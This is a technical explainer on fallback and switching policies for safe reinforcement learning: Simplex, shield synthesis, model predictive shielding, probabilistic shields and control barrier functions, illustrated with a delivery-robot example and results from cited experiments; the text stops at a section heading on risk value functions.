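# Fallback and switching policies: when an agent should hand control to a safer policy

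## Two policies, a monitor and a rule for switching

A fallback policy is a cautious policy that an automated system keeps in reserve. Most of the time the system follows its task policy, which does the job best but may be unsafe. A monitor watches the system and outputs a risk signal. When the signal meets a set condition, called the trigger, control passes to the fallback policy. A return rule, if the design has one, determines when control goes back to the task policy. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance, and one common form of it is the Simplex architecture. It is used in aircraft, cars and walking robots. Interest has grown because controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) can outperform older ones but are hard to prove safe, as certification requires.

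*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case from May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the jets had carried since late 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In this case, the task policy was the pilot and the fallback was a single fixed manoeuvre.

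A fallback need not do the job well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes this asymmetry central to Simplex: the safe controller has only to be simple enough to verify and able to keep or restore safety. There is a practical payoff too, which Hobbs and colleagues point out. Engineers can verify the safety mechanism once and then change the task controller without repeating the work. What they cannot do is stop at the monitor, since runtime assurance, according to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), takes a backup and a switching condition as well as an alarm. (Names vary: primary and backup, advanced and baseline, high-performance and high-assurance. The parts are the same.)

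### A robot at a crossing

In an invented example, a delivery robot comes to a road crossing once per round. Its task policy is to cross, which earns 10 points, and its fallback policy is to stop and wait, which earns 4. The crossing is clear in 80% of rounds and busy in 20%. Crossing carries an accident risk of 0.1% when the road is clear and 2% when it is busy. The example assumes that waiting carries no risk, which would be false for a robot that stops halfway across.

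A robot that always crosses earns 10 per round and has an average risk of 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48%. A robot that crosses when the road is clear and waits when it is busy earns 8.8 and has a risk of 0.08%. Switching is attractive because it removes five sixths of the risk while giving up only 12% of the reward.

The standard model for problems like this is the Markov decision process. The *state* is everything in the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is whether the road is clear or busy. An *action* is what the agent does, here crossing or waiting. A *policy* maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The *reward* is the number the agent tries to make large. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and "Markov" means that nothing earlier affects them. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem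 and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone in wind. If the drone steers north from a certain cell of the map, it moves north with probability *p*, and with probability 1 − *p* the wind carries it diagonally into a building. The robot's case is simpler because a fresh 80/20 draw decides whether the road is clear or busy in the next round, whatever the robot just did.

A constrained Markov decision process represents safety with a second number, the *cost*, which is separate from the reward. For the robot, the cost is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise. The goal is to find the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy a limit on cost.

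Policies also differ in how much information they can use. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish policies that use the whole history, the current state and the time, or the current state alone; an agent may also pick one policy at random at the start and keep it. The same distinction applies to switching. A per-step rule uses only the current state or signal in each round ("wait if busy"). A switching strategy is a plan over many rounds and may depend on history or chance ("wait if busy, and after three busy rounds in a row, wait until noon").

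### Switching once or switching back

In the traditional Simplex design, as *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes it, the safe controller keeps control forever once the decision module has handed it over. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched switches, which return control as soon as the trigger condition lapses, from latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition, such as a fixed delay or a human operator's decision. Auto GCAS latches until the aircraft is on a course that clears the terrain.

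Over a shift of 100 rounds with a monitor that never errs, the robot earns 880 points on average if the switch is reversible. If the switch is one-way, the robot crosses until the first busy round, which comes after four clear ones on average, and then waits for the rest of the shift. It earns about 424 points, barely more than the 400 it would earn by never crossing.

When switching is reversible, small fluctuations near the boundary of the trigger condition can switch control back and forth many times a second, which wears out motors and degrades performance. The usual remedy is a return rule that requires more than the absence of the trigger. Phan and colleagues offer two versions. One simulates the task controller for some number of steps and hands back control only if no trigger fires in that time. The other requires the system to be a set distance away from the switching boundary. Jäger,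 Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, apply such a margin to a real parcel-delivery robot that travels along pavements and must stay within one metre of its path. They prove that the safe controller steadily pulls the robot back towards the path from anywhere inside a certain region around it. Their rule returns control only when a measure of the robot's deviation has fallen below a set fraction of that region's limit.

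### How safe is safe enough

Suppose the operator sets the limit at 0.5%. The operator also needs to specify what this is a percentage of, and there are three main options.

If the limit applies at every step, no single crossing may carry more than a 0.5% risk. Only crossing a clear road meets this limit, so the robot must wait whenever the road is busy.

If the limit applies to average cost, it allows at most 0.5 accidents per 100 rounds over the long run. The task policy averages 0.48, so it meets the limit without any switching, even though it runs a 2% risk of an accident in busy traffic.

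The limit is severe if it applies to the chance of any accident in an episode, where an episode is a shift of 100 rounds. The robot could make only five clear crossings per shift (1 − 0.999⁵ is just under 0.5%) and would have to wait in the other 95 rounds. With the reversible switch, the chance of an accident is fifteen times the limit. The one-way switch meets the limit because it gives up nearly all the work.

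| Rule, with a perfect monitor | Reward per round | Expected accidents per 100 rounds | Chance of any accident in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 10 | 0.48 | 38.2% |
| Wait when busy, then resume | 8.8 | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| Wait for good after the first busy round | 4.24 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Always wait | 4 | 0 | 0% |

(The table counts as though the robot carried on after an accident.)

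*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations. Even per-step limits differ in what they require. Some must hold in every situation the agent could actually meet, and others only on average over the situations possible at that step. Under the weaker, average limit, the robot may cross busy roads after all, because its average over clear and busy rounds is 0.48%.

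The last two columns of the table bear a fixed relation. The chance of at least one accident is never greater than the expected number of accidents:

P(any accident) ≤ E[number of accidents]

So an operator who wants at most a 5% chance of an accident per shift can get it by holding the average to 0.05 accidents per shift. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation, because the limit on the average also rules out some policies that meet the 5% limit. If eight shifts in every hundred have one accident each, the average is 0.08 accidents per shift and the chance of an accident in a given shift is 8%. If instead one shift in a hundred has eight accidents, the average is the same but the chance is only 1%, which is within the operator's 5% limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about robots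 that must avoid collisions. A well-chosen limit on expected cost can imply a limit on collision probability, but the two are not equivalent, and many robotics requirements are naturally stated as limits on probability.

A limit on a total can, however, become a limit at each step if the agent tracks how much it has used. The example in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is an electric car whose total energy use must stay within its battery charge until it reaches a charging station. The driver can meet this limit without planning the total in advance, as long as each leg uses no more than the remaining charge. Wachi and colleagues prove the general version by carrying the unused safety budget forward from step to step. The agent must therefore remember how much it has used, and the switching rule must depend on that amount as well as on current road conditions.

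Episodes also need an end. A robot that waits at every busy road still has a 0.08% risk of an accident per round, so after about 870 rounds, less than nine shifts, it is more likely than not to have had one. Over unlimited time, the chance of an accident approaches certainty for any policy whose risk per round stays above some fixed level. Könighofer and colleagues explain that this is why designers who work with probabilities usually fix a horizon, such as the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

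### Missed hazards and false alarms

The analysis so far assumed a monitor that never errs. Real monitors miss some hazards and raise some false alarms. Suppose the robot's monitor misses one busy round in ten and sounds in 5% of clear rounds. Risk per round then rises from 0.08% to 0.116%, an increase of about 45%. Reward falls only from 8.8 to 8.68, partly because the robot usually crosses safely even when the monitor misses a hazard. An operator who looked only at reward would hardly notice the misses. Even with this low rate of false alarms in clear rounds, about 18% of all alarms are false, because clear rounds outnumber busy ones four to one.

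A more sensitive trigger misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms, so the right sensitivity depends on the job. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with fighter jets. A lift that fails to detect a person in the doorway is dangerous, whereas one that reopens its doors for nobody is a nuisance. For Auto GCAS on fighter jets, false alarms mattered a great deal, partly because they interrupt missions. One pilot also told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, and they would then lose its protection.

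The disruption caused by responding to an alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors for simulated robot arms. When the response was to stop and restart the task, even an ideal detector that caught every failure immediately could raise false alarms in only 2.0 to 3.3% of the runs that would have succeeded before the needless restarts wasted more than the early stops saved.

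### What the surroundings do in return

In the example, traffic is busy in one round out of five, whatever the robot does. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) uses weather to illustrate this kind of "oblivious" environment, one whose behaviour could be fixed before the first move. If the frequencies come from good records, the designer can rely on calculation.

When there are no good records, or the stakes are too high to rely on them, the designer can assume the worst case. Könighofer and colleagues do this by replacing the probabilities in the model with an imaginary opponent that chooses each outcome. In one demonstration they treat a second drone as though it were trying to cause a collision, so their guarantee holds however it actually flies. The drawback is that this assumption gives an improbable event the same weight as a likely one. A robot that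 had to rule out every possible accident at this crossing would never cross, and would earn 4 points every round.

Other environments respond to what the agent has done. Drivers who notice that the robot always gives way may stop slowing down for it. If the share of busy rounds rose from 20% to 50% as a result, the same switching rule would earn 7 points a round instead of 8.8, and nobody could have predicted the drop from records made before the robot arrived. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) model this case in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* by letting the loss at each round depend on the player's current and earlier actions. "Adversary" is the field's term and doesn't imply malice. Even a penalty for changing from one action to another counts as an environment with a memory of one step. In principle, a designer could return to an ordinary Markov decision process by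 including the recent history in the state, but they note that the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the memory. With two actions and a memory of twenty rounds, it exceeds a million.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) gives a recent version of the idea, in which the response is a fixed function of the agent's last *m* policies. The response settles once the agent has kept the same policy for *m* episodes. A shorter trial at least partly measures the drivers' reaction to the old rule.

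Disagreements over when to hand over control depend largely on which of these environments the agent faces and which requirement it must meet. An engineer who assumes the worst and must meet the safety requirement at every step has good reason to want a shield, a component that blocks or replaces any action that would break a stated safety condition. An engineer whose traffic doesn't react to the agent, and who must meet the requirement only on average, can get more reward by optimising it under an average-cost limit. If the drivers are learning the agent's rule, data from past traffic will mislead both engineers. A better measure is then policy regret, which is the shortfall against the best fixed policy, taking into account how the drivers would have responded to that policy.

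## Override any step that cannot be shown recoverable

To keep a system safe at every step, an engineer can have it check where the task policy's next action would lead. The system takes that action only if it leads to a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback policy can still keep the system safe. Otherwise the fallback policy chooses the action. Recoverable is a stricter condition than safe. A rover driving at full speed toward a wall 15 centimetres away hasn't hit anything yet, but if it needs 20 centimetres to stop, no controller can prevent a collision. The rule is attractive because safety no longer depends on the task policy.

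### Why safety follows by induction

Write *x*ₜ for the state at step *t*, *f*(*x*, *u*) for the state that follows when the agent takes action *u* in state *x*, and *R* for the set of recoverable states. The argument needs two properties:

- Every state in *R* is safe.
- If the system is in *R* and the fallback policy acts, the next state is also in *R*.

At each step, the rule computes *x′* = *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*), where *u* is the task policy's proposed action. If *x′* is in *R*, the task policy acts. Otherwise, the fallback policy acts.

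Suppose the system is in *R* at step *t*. If the task policy acts, the next state is *x′*, which the rule requires to be in *R*. If the fallback policy acts, the next state is in *R* by the second property. Either way, *x*ₜ₊₁ is in *R*, so a system that starts in *R* never leaves it and, by the first property, is always safe.

Bastani (2019) gives essentially this proof in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*. The proof assumes nothing about the task policy, which could be a neural network that nobody understands or a program that always picks the worst available action. A bad task policy lowers reward because the fallback then chooses most of the actions. For example, in one version of a simulated pendulum task in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the override fired on 80.6% of steps.

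The proof also assumes that the system starts in *R*, that *f* predicts the next state correctly, and that the fallback keeps the system in *R*, though in practice the switch sometimes comes too late. Most objections to certified per-step rules concern the prediction or the size of *R*.

### Simplex and Neural Simplex

The Simplex architecture applies this argument to engineering. Lui Sha described it in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) presents it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

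For example, a system can sort a list with a fast, unverified program, check the output, and, if it is wrong, sort again with a slow, simple program proven correct. The check can come after the sort because a wrong result does no harm until someone uses it, but a vehicle has to check an action before taking it because a bad action does harm at once.

Simplex consists of an *advanced controller*, which is the task policy, a *baseline controller*, which is the fallback policy, and a *decision module*, which combines the monitor with the trigger. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module but not the advanced controller. Phan and colleagues describe three ways to build the trigger. The decision module can simulate the proposed action for one time step and check whether the system leaves the recoverable region. If the model allows several next states, the module can compute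 and check all of them. Or the designer can shrink the region by the furthest the state could move in one step, and the module hands over control whenever the system is outside the smaller region.

Their simulated rover, for example, has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and can brake at 1.6 metres per second squared, so its braking distance from speed *v* is *v*²/(2 × 1.6), or 0.2 metres from full speed. It must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and the designers add a centimetre for gaps between its sensors. A state is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away at full speed, or 0.26 metres at half speed. Control returns to the task policy only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which guarantees that the trigger won't fire again for the next four steps.

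The original Simplex design did not automatically return control to the task policy after switching to the fallback. This made sense because nothing would have stopped the task policy from repeating its mistake. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues returns control automatically and also retrains the task policy, which is a neural network. While the fallback drives, the network keeps proposing actions, which the vehicle doesn't carry out. A one-step simulation predicts the state each action would have led to, and the learning algorithm heavily penalises actions that would have led to an unrecoverable state.

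Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points in a field of 12 obstacles. The trigger fired in 456 of the runs, and the fallback was in control for 70,974 steps in total, each of which produced one update to the network. They then tested the network by itself, without the fallback, from 1,000 starting points:

| Retraining updates | Runs in which the trigger condition arose | Runs that ran out of time | Runs that reached the target |
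|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, presumably because the updates came from situations where the network had gone wrong. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the result shows improvement only on a course the network had already trained on. Eight failures in a thousand is still too many for the network to drive without the override.

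The second case is a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin pushes blood sugar dangerously low, and the controller can't take a dose back. The fallback is to turn off the pump, the most cautious action available. A state is recoverable if blood sugar will stay above 4 millimoles per litre with the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The trigger fired in 250 of the first 400 runs and then in none of the remaining 9,600. In tests without the fallback, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none.

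The guarantee covers only what the safety condition states. The artificial pancreas is supposed to keep blood sugar between 4 and 11 mmol/L, but the recoverability check concerns only the lower limit. Turning off the insulin pump does not help a patient whose blood sugar is too high.

### From a safety rule to a list of allowed actions

Simplex needs somebody to supply a fallback and work out its recoverable region. Shield synthesis computes both from a description of the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and, when the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds after every change to limit wear.

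1. *Write the safety specification as an automaton.* An automaton here is a simple machine that reads events one at a time and moves between a finite number of states. This one moves to an error state as soon as a rule is broken. To enforce the rule about the valve, it has to record how long ago the valve last changed.
2. *Write an abstract model of the environment as another automaton.* This one describes how the water level can change. It leaves out the heater and its energy use, which matter for reward but not for safety.
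3. *Combine the two.* Each state of the combined machine pairs a state of the specification with a state of the model. The tank gives 602 states.
4. *Treat the result as a game between two players.* The environment chooses what happens to the water level, within the limits of the model, and the controller chooses whether to open or close the valve. The controller loses if the specification ever reaches its error state.
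5. *Find the winning region.* This is the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. The algorithm works backwards. It marks the error states, then every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state whatever the controller does, and repeats until it finds no more. The unmarked states are the winning region.
6. *List the allowed actions.* In each winning state, the shield allows exactly those actions that are certain to lead to another winning state.

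The tank's shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which adds 6 litres at 2 litres a second with no outflow, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again. Both thresholds are computed from the game rather than written into the specification.

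The winning region serves as *R* in the induction, and any strategy that stays inside it can be the fallback, but the second property must now hold for every move the environment could make. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the history so far, that action would create a real chance of breaking the specification later, however well the agent then behaved.

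All this depends on the model. Suppose the tank springs a leak and loses 2 litres a second, which the model rules out. In the published construction, the game then counts as won, and the shield allows every action from then on. This is because the controller only has to succeed in environments that fit the model, and without that limit a shield might not exist. But an operator would want the leak to set off an alarm. Alshiekh and colleagues consider some model unavoidable because without one there is no way to tell which actions are dangerous.

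*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds shields for agents that can't see the full state. These shields need a model of which transitions are possible, but not of how probable each one is. If the only requirement is to avoid bad states, the model must include every transition that can happen, though it may also include some that never do. Perception errors are harder to guard against. The 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues points out that a shield can keep a vehicle out of any state labelled "collision" but can't ensure that the vision system recognises an object correctly.

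Designers can also learn the model from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a statistical method that gives each prediction an uncertainty range, and checks recoverability across the whole range. This provides safety with high probability, but the risk of an error accumulates over a long run. If the check at each step has a 0.01% chance of being wrong, adding those chances over 1,000 steps gives an upper bound of 10% on the chance of any error.

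### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A *preemptive* shield (or pre-shield) gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield (or post-shield) lets the agent choose freely and replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe.

Post-posed shields are closer to Simplex and easier to add to an existing system. They work with a trained policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. During training, however, if the agent chooses to turn left and the shield turns it right, it is unclear which action should get the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either penalising the agent's original choice or giving that choice whatever reward followed. Under either scheme, unsafe actions may remain in the final policy, so the shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues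 also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, so that the shield can take the highest-ranked safe action instead of an arbitrary one.

Preemptive shields avoid the problem because the agent always carries out its own choice. For this to work, the learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions, and Könighofer and colleagues note that several popular algorithms have versions that do. Preemptive shields also interfere less than Simplex, because they leave the agent every safe action rather than only the one a particular fallback would take.

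### What shields did in experiments

In 2017 Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields on four small problems. A robot on a 9-by-9 grid had to visit coloured regions in order, without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing its shield took 2 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for a 15-by-9 grid with a second, moving robot. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, with no effect on the score. For the water tank, learners found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

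These problems had simple safety rules, and for the grids the designers had an exact model. The claim about faster learning also needs some caution. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning using the studies' original code. Some of the studies had started the safe method from easier conditions, or had tuned its settings while leaving the ordinary method at its defaults. When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for this, almost all the reported improvements disappeared. Their criticism doesn't affect the finding that shields prevent violations, because that follows from how a shield is built whenever the model is correct.

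The 2025 review reports newer demonstrations with a package-delivery drone. In the one with a hostile second drone, the shielded agent never collided, and it reached a similar reward to the unshielded agent's in a fraction of the training time.

A more practical obstacle is that few people who train agents know how to write the formal models that shields require. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents an extension of MiniGrid, a popular set of grid worlds, that generates the model automatically, and a Python library that computes the shield from it. In the paper's adversarial environment, an agent must reach a goal without being caught by another character. It earns 1 for reaching the goal, loses 1 if caught, and loses a small amount for each step. The shield allows only actions that carry no risk of capture, whatever the other character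 does. Over five training runs, shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. Unshielded agents never learned to avoid the adversary, and the number of captures kept rising throughout training. Pranger and Könighofer suggest that the shield frees the agent to learn the task instead of learning avoidance by trial and error.

Their tool still lists every state individually, which limits it to small problems. Shields have long had this difficulty because each yes-or-no feature that matters for safety can double the number of states, so twenty more features can multiply it by about a million. Designers can leave out features that don't affect safety. Könighofer and colleagues say that current methods handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

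One way around this is to compute the shield during operation, and only for situations the agent is about to meet. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a two-player version of *Snake*. While a snake travels along a corridor, the shield computes the risk that each possible turn at the next crossing will lead to a crash. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. An earlier shield for a similar problem, computed entirely in advance, took about six hours to look only ten steps ahead.

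The computation time still grows exponentially with the number of steps, and it averaged more than ten seconds at close to 30 steps. The computation is also not guaranteed to finish before the agent reaches the crossing. The method therefore suits only agents that can wait for the answer, as a robot in a corridor usually can.

### Simulating the fallback from the next state

Bastani's *model predictive shielding* avoids listing states in a different way. Before each step, the computer simulates the task policy's action to find the next state, then simulates the fallback policy from there for up to *N* steps. If the fallback avoids unsafe states and reaches a state from which it is known to stay safe forever, the next state is recoverable and the task policy may act. The computation per step grows only in proportion to *N*. If the simulation runs out of time, the computer can treat the next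 state as unrecoverable. The fallback then takes over from the present state, which an earlier check has shown to be recoverable.

The fallback has two stages. For a running robot, a *recovery policy* slows it to a standstill and an *equilibrium policy* then keeps it upright. Only the equilibrium policy needs a proof in advance. The recovery policy can be another neural network, because the simulation tests it again each time. If it would fail from some state, that state counts as unrecoverable and the task policy can't go there, so a poor recovery policy makes the robot slow but not unsafe.

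Bastani tested the method on the cart-pole, a standard problem in which a moving cart has to balance a pole. Over runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the task policy was safe on its own. Over runs of 1,000 steps it was almost never in a safe state, while the shielded version always was. Bastani also tried a shield with the equilibrium policy but no recovery policy. That was safe too, but the cart hardly moved, because it could never leave the small region in which the equilibrium policy works. This shield was too restrictive because its fallback was weak. *R* contains only the states from which the fallback succeeds, so a better fallback would have made *R* larger.

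The proof assumes that the simulation predicts the future exactly. Even in the cart-pole test, Bastani calculated the region for the equilibrium policy from an approximation of the physics, and acknowledges that the formal guarantee doesn't strictly hold in such cases. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the approach to systems with random disturbances. A fallback designed only for safety may also undo the agent's progress, so *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the fixed fallback with a planner that takes the task into account as well.

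### Probabilistic shields

When no action is completely safe, as for a drone in gusty wind, a shield that demanded certainty would block everything. A probabilistic shield allows an action if its risk is below a threshold *δ*. For state *s*, action *a* and a horizon of *h* steps, Pranger and Könighofer define the risk as

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *p*ₘᵢₙ(*s′*, *h* − 1)

The sum is over all possible next states *s′*, and *p*ₘᵢₙ(*s′*, *h* − 1) is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from *s′* in the remaining steps that any policy could achieve. So the formula takes the danger of this action and assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible afterwards. If every action is above the threshold, the shield allows the least risky one. (These risks come from an explicit model. Estimating them from data is a different approach with problems of its own.)

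Tolerating a little risk can help a great deal. Könighofer and colleagues trained a delivery drone in a grid where the wind blew it off course 5% of the time. With a threshold of zero, the drone learned to fly all the way around a group of buildings. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, it flew between them, keeping slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster and got higher rewards than with a threshold of zero or no shield. Pranger and Könighofer found something similar on a slippery path beside lava. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% led to high rewards early in training and only a few falls. Unshielded agents eventually got a reasonable reward but kept falling in.

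But the induction no longer works. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which an agent has four steps and must keep its total risk of disaster to 10%. Action A is harmless and action B has a 10% chance of disaster. The shield allows B on the first step because the agent could choose A from then on and stay within the limit. It allows B on each later step for the same reason. An agent that chooses B all four times therefore has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, which is well over the limit.

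This happens because the shield assumes the agent will be cautious later, and nothing enforces that. A shield could instead record the risks the agent has already taken and refuse B once the agent has used up its 10%. Könighofer and colleagues reject this option because such rules tend to be over-cautious and hard to compute, and because they penalise the agent for past risks that did no harm. Their objection is reasonable if the operator cares about each decision separately, but not if the operator has promised that at most one mission in ten will fail.

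### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets the system adjust the task policy's action instead of replacing it. The designer chooses a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the region where the system must stay, zero on its boundary and negative outside. If *h* can never decrease when it is at zero, the state can't cross the boundary. Designers commonly ensure this by requiring d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh* for some positive constant *α*, which lets the system approach the boundary quickly from far away but ever more slowly as it gets close. At each step the computer finds the action closest to the task policy's choice that meets this condition. Hamilton and colleagues apply a filter of this kind to a simulated spacecraft docking with another. The permitted approach speed falls from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres from the target towards 0.2 at the target. If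 the task policy comes in slightly too fast, the filter makes a slight correction, whereas Simplex would hand the whole spacecraft to another controller. However, the designer has to find a suitable *h*, and Hamilton and colleagues warn that it is difficult to define the safe region explicitly without making it too small.

### Agents that come to depend on the override

An override that works during training can keep the agent from learning to avoid danger. If a parent catches every glass that a child pushes off the table, the child has no reason to stop pushing. In an extreme case, Phan and colleagues trained policies on a simulated pendulum with an override that replaced each unrecoverable action, and the policies learned from the replacements. Without the override, these policies chose an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Other policies received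 a penalty for each unrecoverable action, after which the run ended safely. These policies chose no unrecoverable actions in 1,000 runs of 500 steps.

Hamilton and colleagues looked into the question more thoroughly. They trained 880 agents on a pendulum and on two versions of the docking problem, with two learning algorithms and four kinds of override, and repeated each combination with ten random seeds. Their answer to whether agents become dependent is "sometimes". The table gives success rates for one algorithm and one kind of override:

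| Task | Penalty for triggering the override? | Success with override on | Success with override off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

A penalty made dependence less likely but didn't rule it out. Much of the variation came from random seeds, so two agents trained the same way could differ completely. The agents that did best overall trained without any override and were penalized for breaking the safety rules. Training without an override is fine in a simulator but unacceptable on a real spacecraft. Where training itself must be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend an override combined with a penalty for triggering it. They also found that agents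 learned better with Simplex-style overrides than with barrier filters, which they attribute to Simplex intervening only at the last moment, leaving the agent more room to explore.

In *Snake* experiments by Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, an agent trained with a shield won 698 games when tested without one, while an agent trained without a shield won 870. Penalties for blocked actions raised the first figure to as much as 776. When both agents were tested with a shield, the gap almost vanished, at 906 wins against 913. So an agent may depend heavily on its shield and still do well as long as the shield stays on.

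Some evidence points the other way. Carr and colleagues report that agents trained under a shield can learn to imitate it if the designers phase it out slowly, and that these agents then remain safe without it. The gradual removal may make the difference, since it gives the agent some experience of its own mistakes. In *Learning When to Act*, agents learned to control simulated machines with as few control updates as possible. When the researchers removed both the override and its penalty from training, the agents needed updates 1.27 to 1.84 times as often. Because both were removed together, we can't tell which had been helping.

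If an operator never plans to switch off the override, most of this is about efficiency. It becomes a safety issue if the override can fail, or if someone takes a good record with the override on as evidence that the task policy no longer needs it.

### Hostile moves and changed habits

A winning strategy in the safety game works against every sequence of moves that the model permits, including sequences in which other people study the agent's behaviour and exploit it. For example, if the shield's model allows a car to arrive at the delivery robot's road crossing at any moment and at any speed, the robot will still be safe however much drivers learn about it.

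The game doesn't account for reward or how often the shield intervenes. Once drivers stop slowing down for a robot that always gives way, its earnings fall. If 80% of rounds became busy, it would earn 5.2 points a round, not much more than the 4 it would earn by never crossing, even though the shield had made no errors. The proof of minimal interference doesn't rule this out, because it covers one blocked action at a time. It shows that each override was necessary in the situation where it happened, but not that the agent avoided causing such situations. A robot that sometimes asserted its right of way while a car was still far off might face fewer busy crossings later, but the game would not favour that policy over one that taught every driver in the district to ignore the robot.

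Changes in drivers' habits can also undermine safety if the model relies on the old habits. An engineer who has watched drivers brake for the robot might build a model that assumes they always will, because without that assumption the robot could never leave the pavement. Once drivers stop braking, they are doing something the model excludes, so the safety guarantee no longer applies.

The experiments don't test for either effect. In the 2026 MiniGrid study, the adversary walks a fixed patrol route however often the shield intervenes, even though the shield is designed to handle anything the adversary might do. The usual proof that a shielded agent will learn the best policy available to it also assumes that the environment and the shield together form a fixed Markov decision process. That assumption fails when drivers are still learning, unless the state includes what they have learned.

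## Hand over control when estimated risk is high

A certified shield needs a model of how the world responds to each action, and for most practical tasks nobody has a good enough one. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it knocks the carton over, someone has to clean up before it can try again. No engineer can write equations that predict from a camera image which nudge will topple the carton, but it is possible to record many attempts and note which ones ended in a spill. A learned trigger uses records like these to estimate the risk of the task policy's next action, and it hands control to the fallback policy when the estimate is too high.

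In other tasks the equations exist, but the controller can't observe everything they require. An automated insulin controller reads a blood sugar sensor, which doesn't yet reflect the patient's latest meal or insulin dose. In principle, the controller could keep a probability for every possible hidden state and plan with those. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such a planner with a simpler controller that uses recent readings and doses to estimate how likely each possible dose is to cause harm soon. On ten simulated adults, the simpler controller kept blood sugar in the target range 82.0% of the time, a reported 7.6% improvement over the planner. It took 4.4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 61.9 for the planner.

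Designers who choose this approach give up a certified override's proof of safety, because a learned trigger's reliability depends on how accurately it estimates risk.

### The risk value function

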